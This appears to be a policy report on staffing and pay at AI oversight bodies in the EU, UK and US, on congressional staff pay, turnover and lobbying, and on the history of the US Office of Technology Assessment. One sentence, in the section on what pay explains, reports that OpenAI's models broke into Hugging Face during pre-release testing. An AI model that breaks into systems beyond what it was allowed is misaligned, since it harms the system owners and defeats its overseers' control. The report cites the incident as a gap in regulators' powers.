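Petropoulos and Reddel complained that the office had neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, two of its most important posts, more than 100 days after it was set up. It still had neither in September 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Petropoulos and Reddel mention a suspicion that the Commission's internal rules prevented it from looking outside its own staff for an adviser, in which case a higher salary wouldn't have helped.

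The office has grown considerably since those accounts. Voss counted about 85 staff around the end of 2024, only about 30 of them working on the AI Act. By September 2025 the office had more than 125. In 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of Parliament that it had more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two units that enforce the Act had 71 people once enforcement began (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*), more than twice as many as Voss had counted working on it.

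The safety unit itself doesn't seem to have grown during 2026. It reportedly had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 in the autumn (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, citing the *New York Times*), a difference small enough to come from different ways of counting.

The EU's AI Office is adding staff, but it's unclear how many. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 more contract posts in the two enforcement units during 2027, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* mentions a plan for 53. These figures may overlap, so adding them together could count some posts twice.

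If the Commission fills all 40 posts, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027. Most outside estimates of what the office needs are much higher. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people working on the Act, including 100 in the safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The people making these estimates mostly want strict enforcement, and nobody knows how much work the rules will create.

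The office needs more technical staff now because its legal powers have grown. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and what the companies had changed (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Checking the answers takes engineers who can examine the models, and without enough of them the office has to rely on what the companies tell it. That month, an open letter from three campaign groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing use and test results.

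### The US centre

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. A figure of $15 million also circulated in 2026, but the centre is poorly funded by either figure. If it spent the whole $10 million on salaries at the 2025 federal ceiling, it could pay 51 people, with nothing left for computing, offices or pensions.

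The US AI safety agency has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the agency's parent organisation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since then.

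The centre stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

White House officials have meanwhile taken a larger part in running the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The three were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change.

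In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both are possible, but the critics' fear is harder to dismiss because the centre has stopped publishing its results. Outside researchers can no longer compare them with their own tests, so nobody outside government can tell whether someone has changed a finding.

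### Hiring technologists across the US government

The US government has tried several times to recruit more technologists. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 began an "AI talent surge". The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, let agencies hire AI specialists without the usual ranking of candidates. Like the British class approvals, this made hiring faster without raising salaries. Agencies had hired more than 250 people through the surge by October 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security planned an "AI Corps" of 50. Technologists were also working for the US Digital Service and 18F, two teams created in 2014 to improve government websites and software.

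The Trump administration undid much of this in early 2025. It turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign, and dismissed about 40 of its staff. Another 21 resigned in protest. In March the administration closed 18F, which had around 90 employees. It also dismissed thousands of probationary employees across government, most of whom were in their first or second year and had weaker legal protection. Many of the surge's recruits were in that group, because the surge was little more than a year old. NIST lost about 70 probationary employees.

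In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year posts at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The office's director, Scott Kupor, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the main funders of Leading the Future. Companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed up as partners. They can send managers to the programme on leave, and they agreed to consider its recruits for jobs afterwards.

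The Tech Force offers early-career engineers about as much as the UK institute pays senior researchers, so the federal government can pay salaries that are competitive by public-sector standards. Persuading people that the jobs will last may be harder. Job security has long attracted people to government work, but candidates who remember 2025 will probably trust it less. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary published in October, argued that the government still needed to rebuild its expertise.

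### The pay gap

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical staff at the EU AI Office, the UK institute, AI companies' European offices and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The midpoints in the last column are averages of the two ends of each range.

| Employer | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | $80,500 |
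| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 | $150,500 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | $270,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000 | $331,500 |

At the midpoints of their salary ranges, the companies pay 4.1 times as much as the EU office and 2.2 times as much as the UK institute. The lowest UK salary is $17,000 above the highest EU one. Raising the EU midpoint to the UK's would close only about 28 percent of the EU's gap with the companies, or $70,000 of $251,000.

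The EU figures are official salary grades, and the UK figures come from published pay bands and job advertisements. The company figures come from salaries that employees reported to Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, mostly for jobs in London, Dublin and Munich. These salaries may not be typical, and they exclude shares. Some company roles pay more than $724,000 even without shares.

Low taxes on EU staff narrow the pay gap with the UK but don't close it. A researcher in London on $150,500 keeps a little under $100,000 after income tax and national insurance. That is more than the EU midpoint before deductions, although some EU staff receive allowances for working abroad.

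In the model that Dal Bó and colleagues used for their Mexican trial, a specialist who could earn $331,500 at a company would take the EU job only if they valued public service at $251,000 a year or more, and the UK job only if they valued it at $181,000 or more. Even the UK institute therefore has to rely on people who are unusually committed to public service.

The institute and the EU office also compete with METR for such people. Someone who wants to make AI safer can test AI models at METR and earn at least $25,000 more than the UK institute's highest salary for a senior researcher. Wanting to do useful work may therefore be a weaker reason to choose government than the model implies, unless the candidate especially wants to influence policy or use legal powers that only a government has.

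Matching UK pay would cost the EU very little. Paying 40 people in the safety unit an extra $70,000 each would come to $2.8 million a year before pensions, while the office could fine a company with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million. But the pay grades cover the whole Commission, and other staff would ask why one unit should be exempt.

### What pay explains and what it doesn't

The size of the EU AI Office was apparently limited mainly by the number of posts the Commission had funded, rather than by low pay. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in late 2025 the Office had 125 of the 140 staff it was aiming for. It passed 140 the next year without changing its pay scales.

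Pay may matter more for who fills the posts than for how many are filled. A lawyer or a recent graduate gives up much less by joining the European Commission than a senior engineer from an AI company does. This could help explain the long vacancies at the top of the EU AI Office, where candidates have the best alternatives. But the US AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano, a well-known former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety within months of opening, on a federal salary. A few very good people will accept low pay if the job is important and the employer can make an offer quickly.

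People have also moved in both directions between the UK and the EU. At least two members of the AI Office left for the UK institute in 2025, as one would expect from the difference in pay. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from the UK institute to the EU safety unit, and Simon Möller joined the office from Google. These are only a few cases, but the two who joined the office evidently saw something in it that their higher-paying employers lacked, possibly a law to enforce.

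The UK institute's advantage is hard to attribute to pay because it had several other advantages. Besides hiring faster and from more countries, it began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's initial €46.5 million. It has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, which researchers need for most testing, while Gardhouse and colleagues found the AI Office's plans for getting computing power unclear. The institute is also in London, where many AI specialists already live. Estimating what pay alone contributed would require something like the Mexican trial, and records of why candidates turned down offers would also help.

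Staff numbers also overstate the gap between the UK and the EU, because the two bodies do different jobs. Most of the AI Office's six units have little to do with advanced models, and some promote the use of AI. The fairest comparison is between the UK's 90 technical staff and the roughly 40 people in the EU safety unit. The EU unit also has legal duties that the UK institute doesn't.

The US centre's troubles have little to do with pay scales. The top federal salary of $195,200 is higher than the top of the UK institute's range, although the centre competes with American companies, which can offer more than their European offices do. Higher pay wouldn't have protected the director whom the administration fired within days, and it wouldn't restart publication. It might even make staff more reluctant to resign when asked to change a finding.

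Some problems come from the law itself. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the *New York Times* reported that it was unclear whether the EU could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Better-paid staff could have understood the incident sooner, but they couldn't have widened the office's powers.

### Objections to special pay

Other civil servants are likely to be the first to object to special pay. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the UK institute's policy staff earn between $49,000 and $74,000, less than half what its senior technical staff earn. Policy staff at the EU's AI Office are on the same pay range as its engineers, so the UK institute pays some of its policy staff less than the EU would. An official who turns test results into advice for ministers might reasonably feel that this work is as important as the technical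 work.

The best reply is that the allowance pays for a scarce skill, not for the importance of the work. AI companies' European offices also pay policy and legal staff much less than senior engineers, although pay for those staff still starts at about $199,000. The government can reduce the allowance if the skill becomes more common. But officials in other fields, such as cybersecurity or medicine, could also argue that their skills are scarce, and each new exception makes the next one harder to refuse.

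Hiring without open competition may also be unfair. AI research is a small field in which many people know each other, so a team that can hire quickly may choose former colleagues and overlook equally good people it has never met. Interviews test whether a candidate can do the job, but open competition is meant to find out whether somebody else would do it better.

Another objection is that specialists will soon leave for industry, taking what they learned at public expense. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. British exceptions are meant to provide skills for a fixed period, and the US Tech Force limits its posts to two years, so departures are expected under both. Short stays can be worthwhile because some specialists would never accept a permanent government job, but they make it harder for the government to build up experience.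 Higher pay should keep some staff longer, but it can't close a gap this large.

Hiring from AI companies also creates conflicts of interest. The UK institute says that many of its staff used to work at leading industrial and academic laboratories. People who leave an AI company may keep shares in it, and as Uuk noted in October, both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list on the stock market. Those shares could be worth far more than a researcher's government salary, and a critical report on the former employer might reduce their value. The investor Ian Hogarth agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building large AI models when he became the first chair of what is now the UK institute. Requiring all recruits to sell their shares would be safer, but shares in private companies are hard to sell and some candidates would refuse.

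Conflicts of interest can also arise where pay isn't the main concern. In June 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen made Jim Hagemann Snabe, who had chaired the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens, a special envoy for industrial AI. The appointment drew criticism over possible conflicts of interest (Euronews, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*, 2026). Snabe doesn't work for the AI Office, and his job is to promote AI in industry, not to regulate it.

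A government can still hire from industry and reduce these conflicts by keeping staff away from work on their former employers. This is much easier for a large organisation. An institute with 90 technical staff can assign a Google model to people who have never worked there. A unit of 36 may have only one or two people who can run a particular test, and if one of them came from Google, it may have to either accept a conflict of interest or skip the test.

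## Pay and turnover among US congressional staff

Members of Congress have more freedom to set salaries than managers at the EU AI Office do, but many congressional policy aides are young and plan to leave soon.

### Office budgets and the pay ceiling

Each House member gets an annual budget for staff, rent, travel and mail. These budgets averaged about $1.93 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (2025). Every member's budget includes $1,434,751 for staff, but members can spend more or less than that on salaries. House members have been limited to 18 permanent employees since 1975. Senators' budgets averaged about $4.6 million and are larger for states with more people.

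House staff must earn between $45,000 and $228,000 a year in 2026. An office that spent $1,434,751 on salaries for 18 people would pay them an average of about $79,700. If it paid one of them the maximum, the other 17 would average about $71,000.

Members of Congress earn $174,000 a year and have not had a raise since 2009. The law gives them an automatic increase each year, based on private-sector wages, unless Congress blocks it. Congress has blocked it every year since, usually through a clause in a larger spending bill without a separate vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salaries of Members of Congress* (2025). Inflation cut the value of the salary by about 32 percent between 2009 and the end of 2024.

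The freeze also held down the pay of senior staff. Until 2020, the maximum staff salary was slightly below members' pay. In House members' offices, the maximum stayed at $168,411 from 2009 to 2019 and lost about 16 percent of its value to inflation.

### What staff earn

The table gives median pay in 2025 and the change since 2021, both in 2026 dollars. The House figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026), and the Senate figures come from its companion report. Legislative assistants and correspondents do most of the daily policy work.

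| Role | House office | Change since 2021 | Senate office | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | $61,643 | +13.8% | $58,173 | +6.1% |
| Legislative correspondent | $62,921 | −5.4% | $68,551 | +15.0% |
| Legislative assistant | $80,110 | +10.9% | $93,124 | −6.6% |
| Legislative director | $122,657 | +5.8% | $176,778 | +1.7% |
| Chief of staff | $190,046 | −7.3% | $227,901 | +7.4% |

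Committees pay more. The median professional staff member on a House committee, a job that usually involves policy work, earned $129,509, and the median staff director earned $228,032, according to the Congressional Research Service.

These figures come from small samples, usually 45 people per role in the House and 25 in the Senate. They cover only people who held the same job for a whole year, so they leave out new recruits and those who were promoted or left. The 2025 figure for House legislative correspondents comes from 28 people, so their apparent pay cut may be due to chance.

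### Fewer policy staff, and short careers

The House has fewer staff than it had in the 1970s. *Keeping Congress Competent*, a report by the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, found that House committees employed 2,027 people in 1979 and 1,272 in 2005. Members also moved personal staff from Washington to their districts, where most of the work is helping constituents. Nearly three-quarters of personal staff worked in Washington in 1976, but half did by 2005.

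Senate staff grew from 4,916 in 1987 to 5,723 in 2020 while House staff shrank, but in both chambers staff shifted from committees to members' own offices, according to the Congressional Research Service. This probably matters for technical subjects, because committee staff are usually more specialised.

The average congressional aide has worked in Congress for 3.1 years, according to *Congressional Brain Drain*, a report by Furnas and LaPira for the think tank New America. They surveyed nearly 800 staff in 2017 and 2019. About 65 percent planned to leave Congress within five years, and 43 percent by the end of the two-year Congress then in session. The average legislative aide worked on two to six subjects a day.

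Some of these people probably stayed longer than they planned. The political scientist Elisa Wirsching analysed payroll records from 2001 to 2016 and found that a little over 15 percent of full-time staff left Congress each year. At that rate, about 28 percent would leave over two years, well below the 43 percent, although the two studies cover different years and somewhat different groups of staff.

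Congress loses knowledge when experienced aides leave. Furnas and LaPira found that aides who had worked in Congress longer knew measurably more about its procedures and about important policy topics, regardless of their assignments.

### The 2021 and 2022 changes

In August 2021 Speaker Nancy Pelosi raised the ceiling on House staff salaries from $173,900 to $199,300, which allowed aides to earn more than the members they worked for. The new ceiling matched the salary of senior officials in the executive branch, and it has risen with that salary since. In March 2022 Congress increased the money for House members' offices by 21 percent, from $640 million to $774 million.

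Joshua McCrain, a political scientist at the University of Utah, predicted on the website Good Authority in 2021 that the changes would do little for most staff. A typical House office had at most two people earning more than $100,000, so few aides were near the pay ceiling. Larger budgets might not help either, because office budgets grew by about 14 percent between 2008 and 2010 without any apparent effect on salaries, and members typically spent only about three-quarters of their budgets on staff.

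McCrain was largely right about the ceiling in House offices. The median House chief of staff earned $185,000 in 2025, about $40,000 below the limit, and had less purchasing power than in 2021. In the Senate, by contrast, at least half of the chiefs of staff in the sample earned exactly the maximum, $173,900, in 2021. The Senate raised its own ceiling in 2022, and by 2025 the median salary of its chiefs of staff had risen to $221,850.

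This time, larger budgets coincided with higher pay, especially for junior staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes in Pay for Selected House Member Staff Positions, 2021-2022* (2023) found that average pay rose 26 percent in one year for staff assistants, 18 percent for legislative assistants and 10 percent for chiefs of staff. After inflation, the gains were about 16, 9 and 1.5 percent.

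The budget increase may not explain all of this. Employers across the economy were raising wages in 2022, so offices might have had to pay more anyway. But House legislative assistants' pay also rose relative to that of federal civil servants in Washington, whose pay scale fell about 2 percent after inflation between 2021 and 2025.

Pay gains mostly stopped after the first year. The median legislative assistant earned $80,046 in 2022 and $80,110 in 2025, in 2026 dollars. Members' office budgets stayed the same from 2023 to 2025 while prices rose, which left little room for further raises.

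A spending bill that House and Senate negotiators released on 8 December 2026 would raise total funding for House members' offices by $225 million, to $1.075 billion, according to *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR* (Nehls, 2026). This increase of about 26 percent would be larger than the one in 2022.

### Whether low pay makes staff leave

Higher pay helps Congress mainly if it attracts better staff or persuades them to stay. Researchers disagree about whether it improves retention, and all their data predate the 2021 and 2022 changes.

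Furnas and LaPira blame low pay for much of the turnover. They found that salaries for legislative, communications and administrative staff had fallen since 2007–2008, and that about half of the staff who wanted to move to the private sector hoped to become lobbyists. In Roll Call's *Will COVID-19 close the revolving door?*, LaPira said that most staff "already have their mind set on leaving".

Brant (2024), in *Polarization and the Ties That Bind*, found that congressional aides' salaries did not significantly predict whether they planned to leave or did leave. Brant surveyed staff in 2018 and checked a year later who had left. Staff were more likely both to plan to leave and to leave if political polarisation had affected their job satisfaction. Those who thought poorly of their co-workers were also more likely to plan to leave.

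Furnas and LaPira described a workforce with falling pay and high turnover. Low pay may have driven people out, but something else could have caused both. Brant compared individuals, which is a better test of whether the worst-paid aides are the most likely to leave. But almost everyone in that comparison could have earned more elsewhere. If an aide on $60,000 and an aide on $90,000 both have much better offers from lobbying firms, their salaries may not predict which one leaves, even if a large raise for everyone would persuade many to stay.

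Aides with higher salaries are also likely to get better outside offers, because they are more senior and know more people. That could hide an effect of pay on departures. Brant suggests another explanation, that people who care a lot about money don't take jobs in Congress. Brant also warns against reading the result as a reason not to pay staff more.

An earlier, preliminary analysis by Brant, published on LegBranch, found that staff who were unhappy with their pay or felt burned out were more likely to plan to leave. This need not conflict with the later analysis, because dissatisfaction with pay depends on what people think they could earn elsewhere or what their colleagues earn, as well as on the salary itself.

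Staff members' stated plans were a good guide to whether they would leave. Of those who said they were very likely to leave their job within a year, 82 percent did, compared with 19 percent of those who said they were very unlikely to. Committee staff were about half as likely as members' personal staff to say they were very likely to leave. Higher pay may be one reason, but committee staff also get to specialise and have less contact with constituents.

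McCrain studied staff who changed jobs within Congress, using career and salary data from 2001 to 2018. They tended to move to offices that spent more of their resources on policy and had better connections, rather than seek slightly higher pay. Their experience in these offices later earned them more as lobbyists.

On this account, congressional staff accept low pay partly because the job trains them for a better-paid career. That prospect also helps explain why members of Congress can fill vacancies easily, but the replacements know less than the people who left.

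McCrain estimates that staff in some jobs could earn three to five times as much by leaving. At the low end of that range, a legislative assistant earning $80,000 could make $240,000 elsewhere, and a 10 percent raise would close only 5 percent of the gap. The EU AI Office has the same problem with senior engineers. McCrain proposes a pay scale with minimum salaries that rise with experience. This would help junior staff, who don't benefit from a higher pay ceiling, but members would have to give up some control over their offices.

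The Mexican government varied pay at random, which was not possible in any of these studies. The 2022 increase offers a partial substitute, because some offices passed on more of it to their staff than others. Comparing departures between offices that gave larger and smaller raises would be a better test than a single survey, as long as the offices that gave the largest raises were not already better places to work.

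### What connections are worth to a lobbyist

The best-studied reason staff leave Congress is to join lobbying firms. McCrain's *Cashing In On Connections* estimates what former staff gain from the people they know. It counts a lobbyist's former colleagues from any congressional office who still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year in the new job.

A lobbyist with 128 such connections brought in about $155,000 more a year in client fees than one with the average of 70, or about $2,700 per connection, after allowing for differences such as job title. For lobbyists with certain backgrounds, the gain was $360,000. These figures come from a working paper and are not the lobbyists' salaries. Well-connected people may also be better lobbyists for other reasons.

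The measure counts only former colleagues who are still in Congress. If higher pay persuaded most aides to stay longer, those who left would therefore keep more of these contacts and could become more valuable to lobbying firms.

### Turning down raises to avoid a lobbying ban

US law bars former senior staff from lobbying their old colleagues for a year. The ban covers aides who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary, a threshold that has been $130,500 since 2009. Former House staff may not lobby the members, offices and committees they worked for, and former Senate staff may not lobby any Senate office. The threshold dates from 1989, but Congress strengthened enforcement in 2007 after a scandal involving the lobbyist Jack Abramoff.

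Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* shows that some staff kept their pay just below the threshold. The study matched the salaries of 59,471 full-time staff from 2001 to 2016 with lobbying disclosures and found that 4,527 of them later became lobbyists.

The number of staff normally falls gradually towards the top of the pay scale. If staff are avoiding the ban, their number should drop suddenly at exactly 75 percent of a member's pay. Wirsching found no such drop before the 2007 law, but afterwards there were about 18 percent more staff just below that level than just above it.

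The pattern was stronger in the Senate, where the ban is wider, and among committee staff, whose connections are worth more to lobbyists. One aide told Wirsching that a colleague had refused a raise, saying "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban".

Wirsching also studied aides whose pay fell from above the threshold to below it. This made them about two to three percentage points more likely to leave for lobbying within a year. The average rate for all staff was 1.5 percent. Those who became lobbyists brought in about $215,000 in their first year, against $98,000 for former staff subject to the ban. The gap largely disappeared after that year.

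The sudden drop at the threshold is strong evidence that the rule changed salaries, because it is hard to think of another reason why it would appear there only after 2007. The link with later careers is less certain, since aides choose whether to take a pay cut and those who do may already have a lobbying job in mind. Wirsching checked whether pay cuts elsewhere on the scale, or before 2007, had similar effects and mostly found that they did not. But only 796 staff moved below the threshold after the law took effect.

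A congressional aide who earns $128,000 and plans to become a lobbyist may turn down a $5,000 raise, because accepting it would restrict whom they could lobby in their first year after leaving.

The threshold has also become more important since 2021, because staff salaries have risen while members' pay has not. The median salary of a deputy chief of staff in a House office rose from $117,583 in 2021 to $139,100 in 2025, and that of a House committee counsel rose from $125,000 to $146,699, so both medians crossed the $130,500 threshold. Higher pay may now be extending the ban to more staff, tempting more of them to keep their salaries below the threshold, or both. Congress could prevent staff from avoiding the ban this way by applying it to particular duties instead of salaries.

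### Future lobbyists while they are still in Congress

The prospect of a lobbying job can also change how staff behave before they leave. Shepherd and You (2020) found that members of Congress who employed future lobbyists got more legislative work done and that their offices gave lobbying firms more access.

This may be because ambitious aides work harder to show potential employers what they can do, or because lobbying firms hire the aides who were already the most productive. The access is easier to explain as an investment in a future employer, although an office that deals with many lobbying firms may also give its staff more chances to join one.

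If the first explanation is right, Congress benefits somewhat from the revolving door, and closing it completely might make the jobs less attractive to able people. Raising pay would not remove aides' incentive to please lobbying firms unless salaries came close to what those firms offer, but it could reduce the number of aides who see Congress mainly as preparation for lobbying.

### Staff who handle AI

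There is very little evidence on the pay or turnover of technically trained staff who work on AI. The Congressional Research Service's pay reports group staff by job title, and none of the titles for House offices, Senate offices or House committees is technical. The underlying records don't include education or previous experience, and they omit technologists on fellowships funded by outside organisations.

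In a House member's office, AI probably falls to a legislative assistant who earns about $80,000 and covers several other subjects. A committee could more realistically employ a specialist. The median senior professional staff member on a House committee earned $174,664 in 2025, about the same as the top of the UK AI Security Institute's range for senior technical staff. But even the $228,000 ceiling on committee staff pay is below the $241,000 at which senior technical pay starts in AI companies' European offices.

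Findings about congressional staff in general may not apply to engineers and other technical staff. Most of the research treats lobbying as the main alternative to a job in Congress, and a lobbyist's value depends heavily on contacts. An engineer doesn't need contacts in Congress to return to a technical job, so a ban on contacting former colleagues would do little to keep engineers on a congressional staff.

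## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The OTA gave Congress a technical staff that didn't belong to any one member or committee. Its experts did technology assessment, which means studying a technology's likely effects and the policy options for lawmakers.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

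Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, first proposed the office in 1967, when many people were starting to worry about the side effects of new technology. The idea moved slowly for several years. Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*, argues that Congress acted because it distrusted the executive branch. The Johnson administration had misled members about the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration was losing their confidence. Members also had to vote on expensive projects such as missile defences and a supersonic airliner, and much of their technical advice came from the agencies that wanted the money. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, also concludes that Congress's wish for independent advice mattered more than concern for the environment.

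Congress therefore created OTA mainly as a check on the president's experts. Lobbyists were a lesser concern, although lawmakers could use an OTA study to question either group.

Some critics expected an "Office of Technology Harassment" that would attack industry. Others thought existing congressional agencies could do the work more cheaply, an objection raised again in 1995. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco.

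The office opened in early 1974 and nearly failed. Members of Congress on its governing board placed their own aides on the staff, and Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, drew particular suspicion. Daddario, by then OTA's director, resigned abruptly in May 1977. A week later a Republican left the board, complaining that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied this, and Daddario denied that Kennedy had forced him out, but some conservatives remembered the episode for years.

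The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took control of hiring. He recalled telling a senator who threatened to halve the budget, "I would rather have half the budget and a credible organization". The physicist John Gibbons succeeded Peterson in 1979 and ran the office until 1993, a period that some call its golden age.

### From request to report

Most assessments went through the same stages:

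1. A committee chair asked for a study. OTA also required the agreement of the committee's senior member from the other party, and usually consulted other committees that dealt with the subject.
2. The Technology Assessment Board decided whether to approve the request. Its voting members were six senators and six representatives, half from each party, whichever party controlled Congress.
3. OTA recruited an advisory panel of people who disagreed with each other. Its panel for a 1993 study of drug companies' costs included activists and company officials.
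4. A small team did the research and wrote the report, with help from workshops and contractors. In the 1970s contractors wrote many of the reports, but permanent staff later did most of the work.
5. Outside experts and interested groups criticised the drafts.
6. The finished report set out several policy options and their likely effects without recommending one. Staff then briefed members and condensed the report to a single page. One representative asked whether the page could be double-spaced.

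Companies helped inform OTA's reports, as they do when they brief lawmakers privately, but OTA's panels also included the companies' opponents, who had good reason to point out what the companies had omitted. OTA's staff, not the panel, decided what each report said.

The policy of making no recommendations annoyed some readers. A leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that members needed "clear strategic advice" instead of a list. But members who disagreed about what to do could still use the same report.

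An assessment typically took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars. OTA produced 20 to 30 reports a year in its mature years and about 750 publications in total, including shorter papers. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) puts its budget at $2 million in 1974 and $21.3 million in 1995. The 1995 budget is about $33 million in 2019 prices, more than three times the current budget of the US centre that tests AI models. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 from 1985. About 200 people worked there in the early 1990s, a count that probably includes contractors. OTA also consulted up to 2,000 outsiders a year.

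Hiring for technical skill alone didn't work well. A former employee told Keiper that recruits with only a science background often left within months because they found policy work too "ambiguous". Many of those who stayed had trained in more than one field.

### The study of lie detectors

In February 1983 Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked OTA to review the scientific evidence on polygraphs. A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and changes in the skin, and an examiner uses these readings to judge whether the person is lying.

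The question became urgent in March, when President Reagan told agencies to change their rules so that they could require employees to take the test during leak investigations. The Pentagon also planned to test people before giving them access to certain secrets, and at irregular intervals afterwards. Employees who refused could lose that access or, in a leak investigation, their jobs.

OTA's 12-member panel included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official and psychologists who disagreed about how well polygraph tests worked. The CIA, the FBI and the American Polygraph Association were among those that supplied information or commented on drafts. OTA did no experiments of its own, which helped it present its findings within nine months.

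The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) found meaningful evidence of the polygraph's validity only for criminal investigations of specific incidents. Even there, examiners correctly identified anywhere from 17 to 100 percent of the guilty across 28 studies of acceptable quality. OTA concluded that examiners did better than chance but made a significant number of errors. It found only four relevant studies of employee screening, all with serious flaws, and none had measured whether the test was accurate for that purpose.

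OTA also explained why screening would go wrong even with a very good test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employees are guilty of something and the test is right 95 percent of the time.

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Employees tested | 50 | 950 |
| Test indicates lying | 47 | 47 |
| Test indicates honesty | 3 | 903 |

Half of the people the test identifies as liars are innocent, and that share rises as guilt gets rarer. If only five of the 1,000 were guilty, the test would catch about five guilty people and accuse about 50 innocent ones. The Pentagon's plan could have covered 2.4 million of its own employees and 1.3 million contractor employees.

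In November the committee, relying heavily on OTA's findings, recommended that the Pentagon drop its plan. But the study probably didn't change many Democrats' minds. The committee had already rejected the science behind polygraphs in 1965 and 1976, and Brooks had persuaded Congress in July, before OTA reported, to delay the Pentagon's rules until the following April.

The Republicans are better evidence of its influence. Horton and four others opposed a policy of their own party's president, writing that they were "persuaded by evidence presented to the Committee by the Office of Technology Assessment", according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983). Six other Republicans dissented, arguing that the CIA's long use of the polygraph suggested it had some value and pointing to the evidence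 from criminal investigations.

According to Keiper, the study was also a major influence on the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which barred most private employers from using lie detectors. The Senate passed its version by 69 votes to 27 (CIA, *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation*, 1988), and the House approved the final text by 251 to 120 (Los Angeles Times, *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests*). Cross (1989) estimated in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* that the law would end 85 percent of the polygraph tests then given in the United States.

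OTA's study is less closely connected to the 1988 law than to the committee's report. OTA had studied the federal government's use of polygraphs, while the law applied to private employers and exempted government agencies. The finding about screening was still relevant, because many companies were testing people they didn't suspect of anything in particular. Cross attributes the law to concern for employees' rights as well as doubts about the test's reliability, and OTA had deliberately left rights out of its study. The study can therefore explain only part of why the law passed.

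### The papers on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, often called Star Wars, a plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. OTA hired the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, to examine whether lasers and other directed-energy weapons in space could shoot missiles down. Carter's paper, published in April 1984, concluded that such a defence was so unlikely to work as promised that neither the public nor the government should count on it.

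The White House and the Pentagon protested angrily. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of disclosing sensitive information and of trying to discredit the missile defence programme. Experts from the missile defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed Carter's technical claims. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it. Heritage replied that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence.

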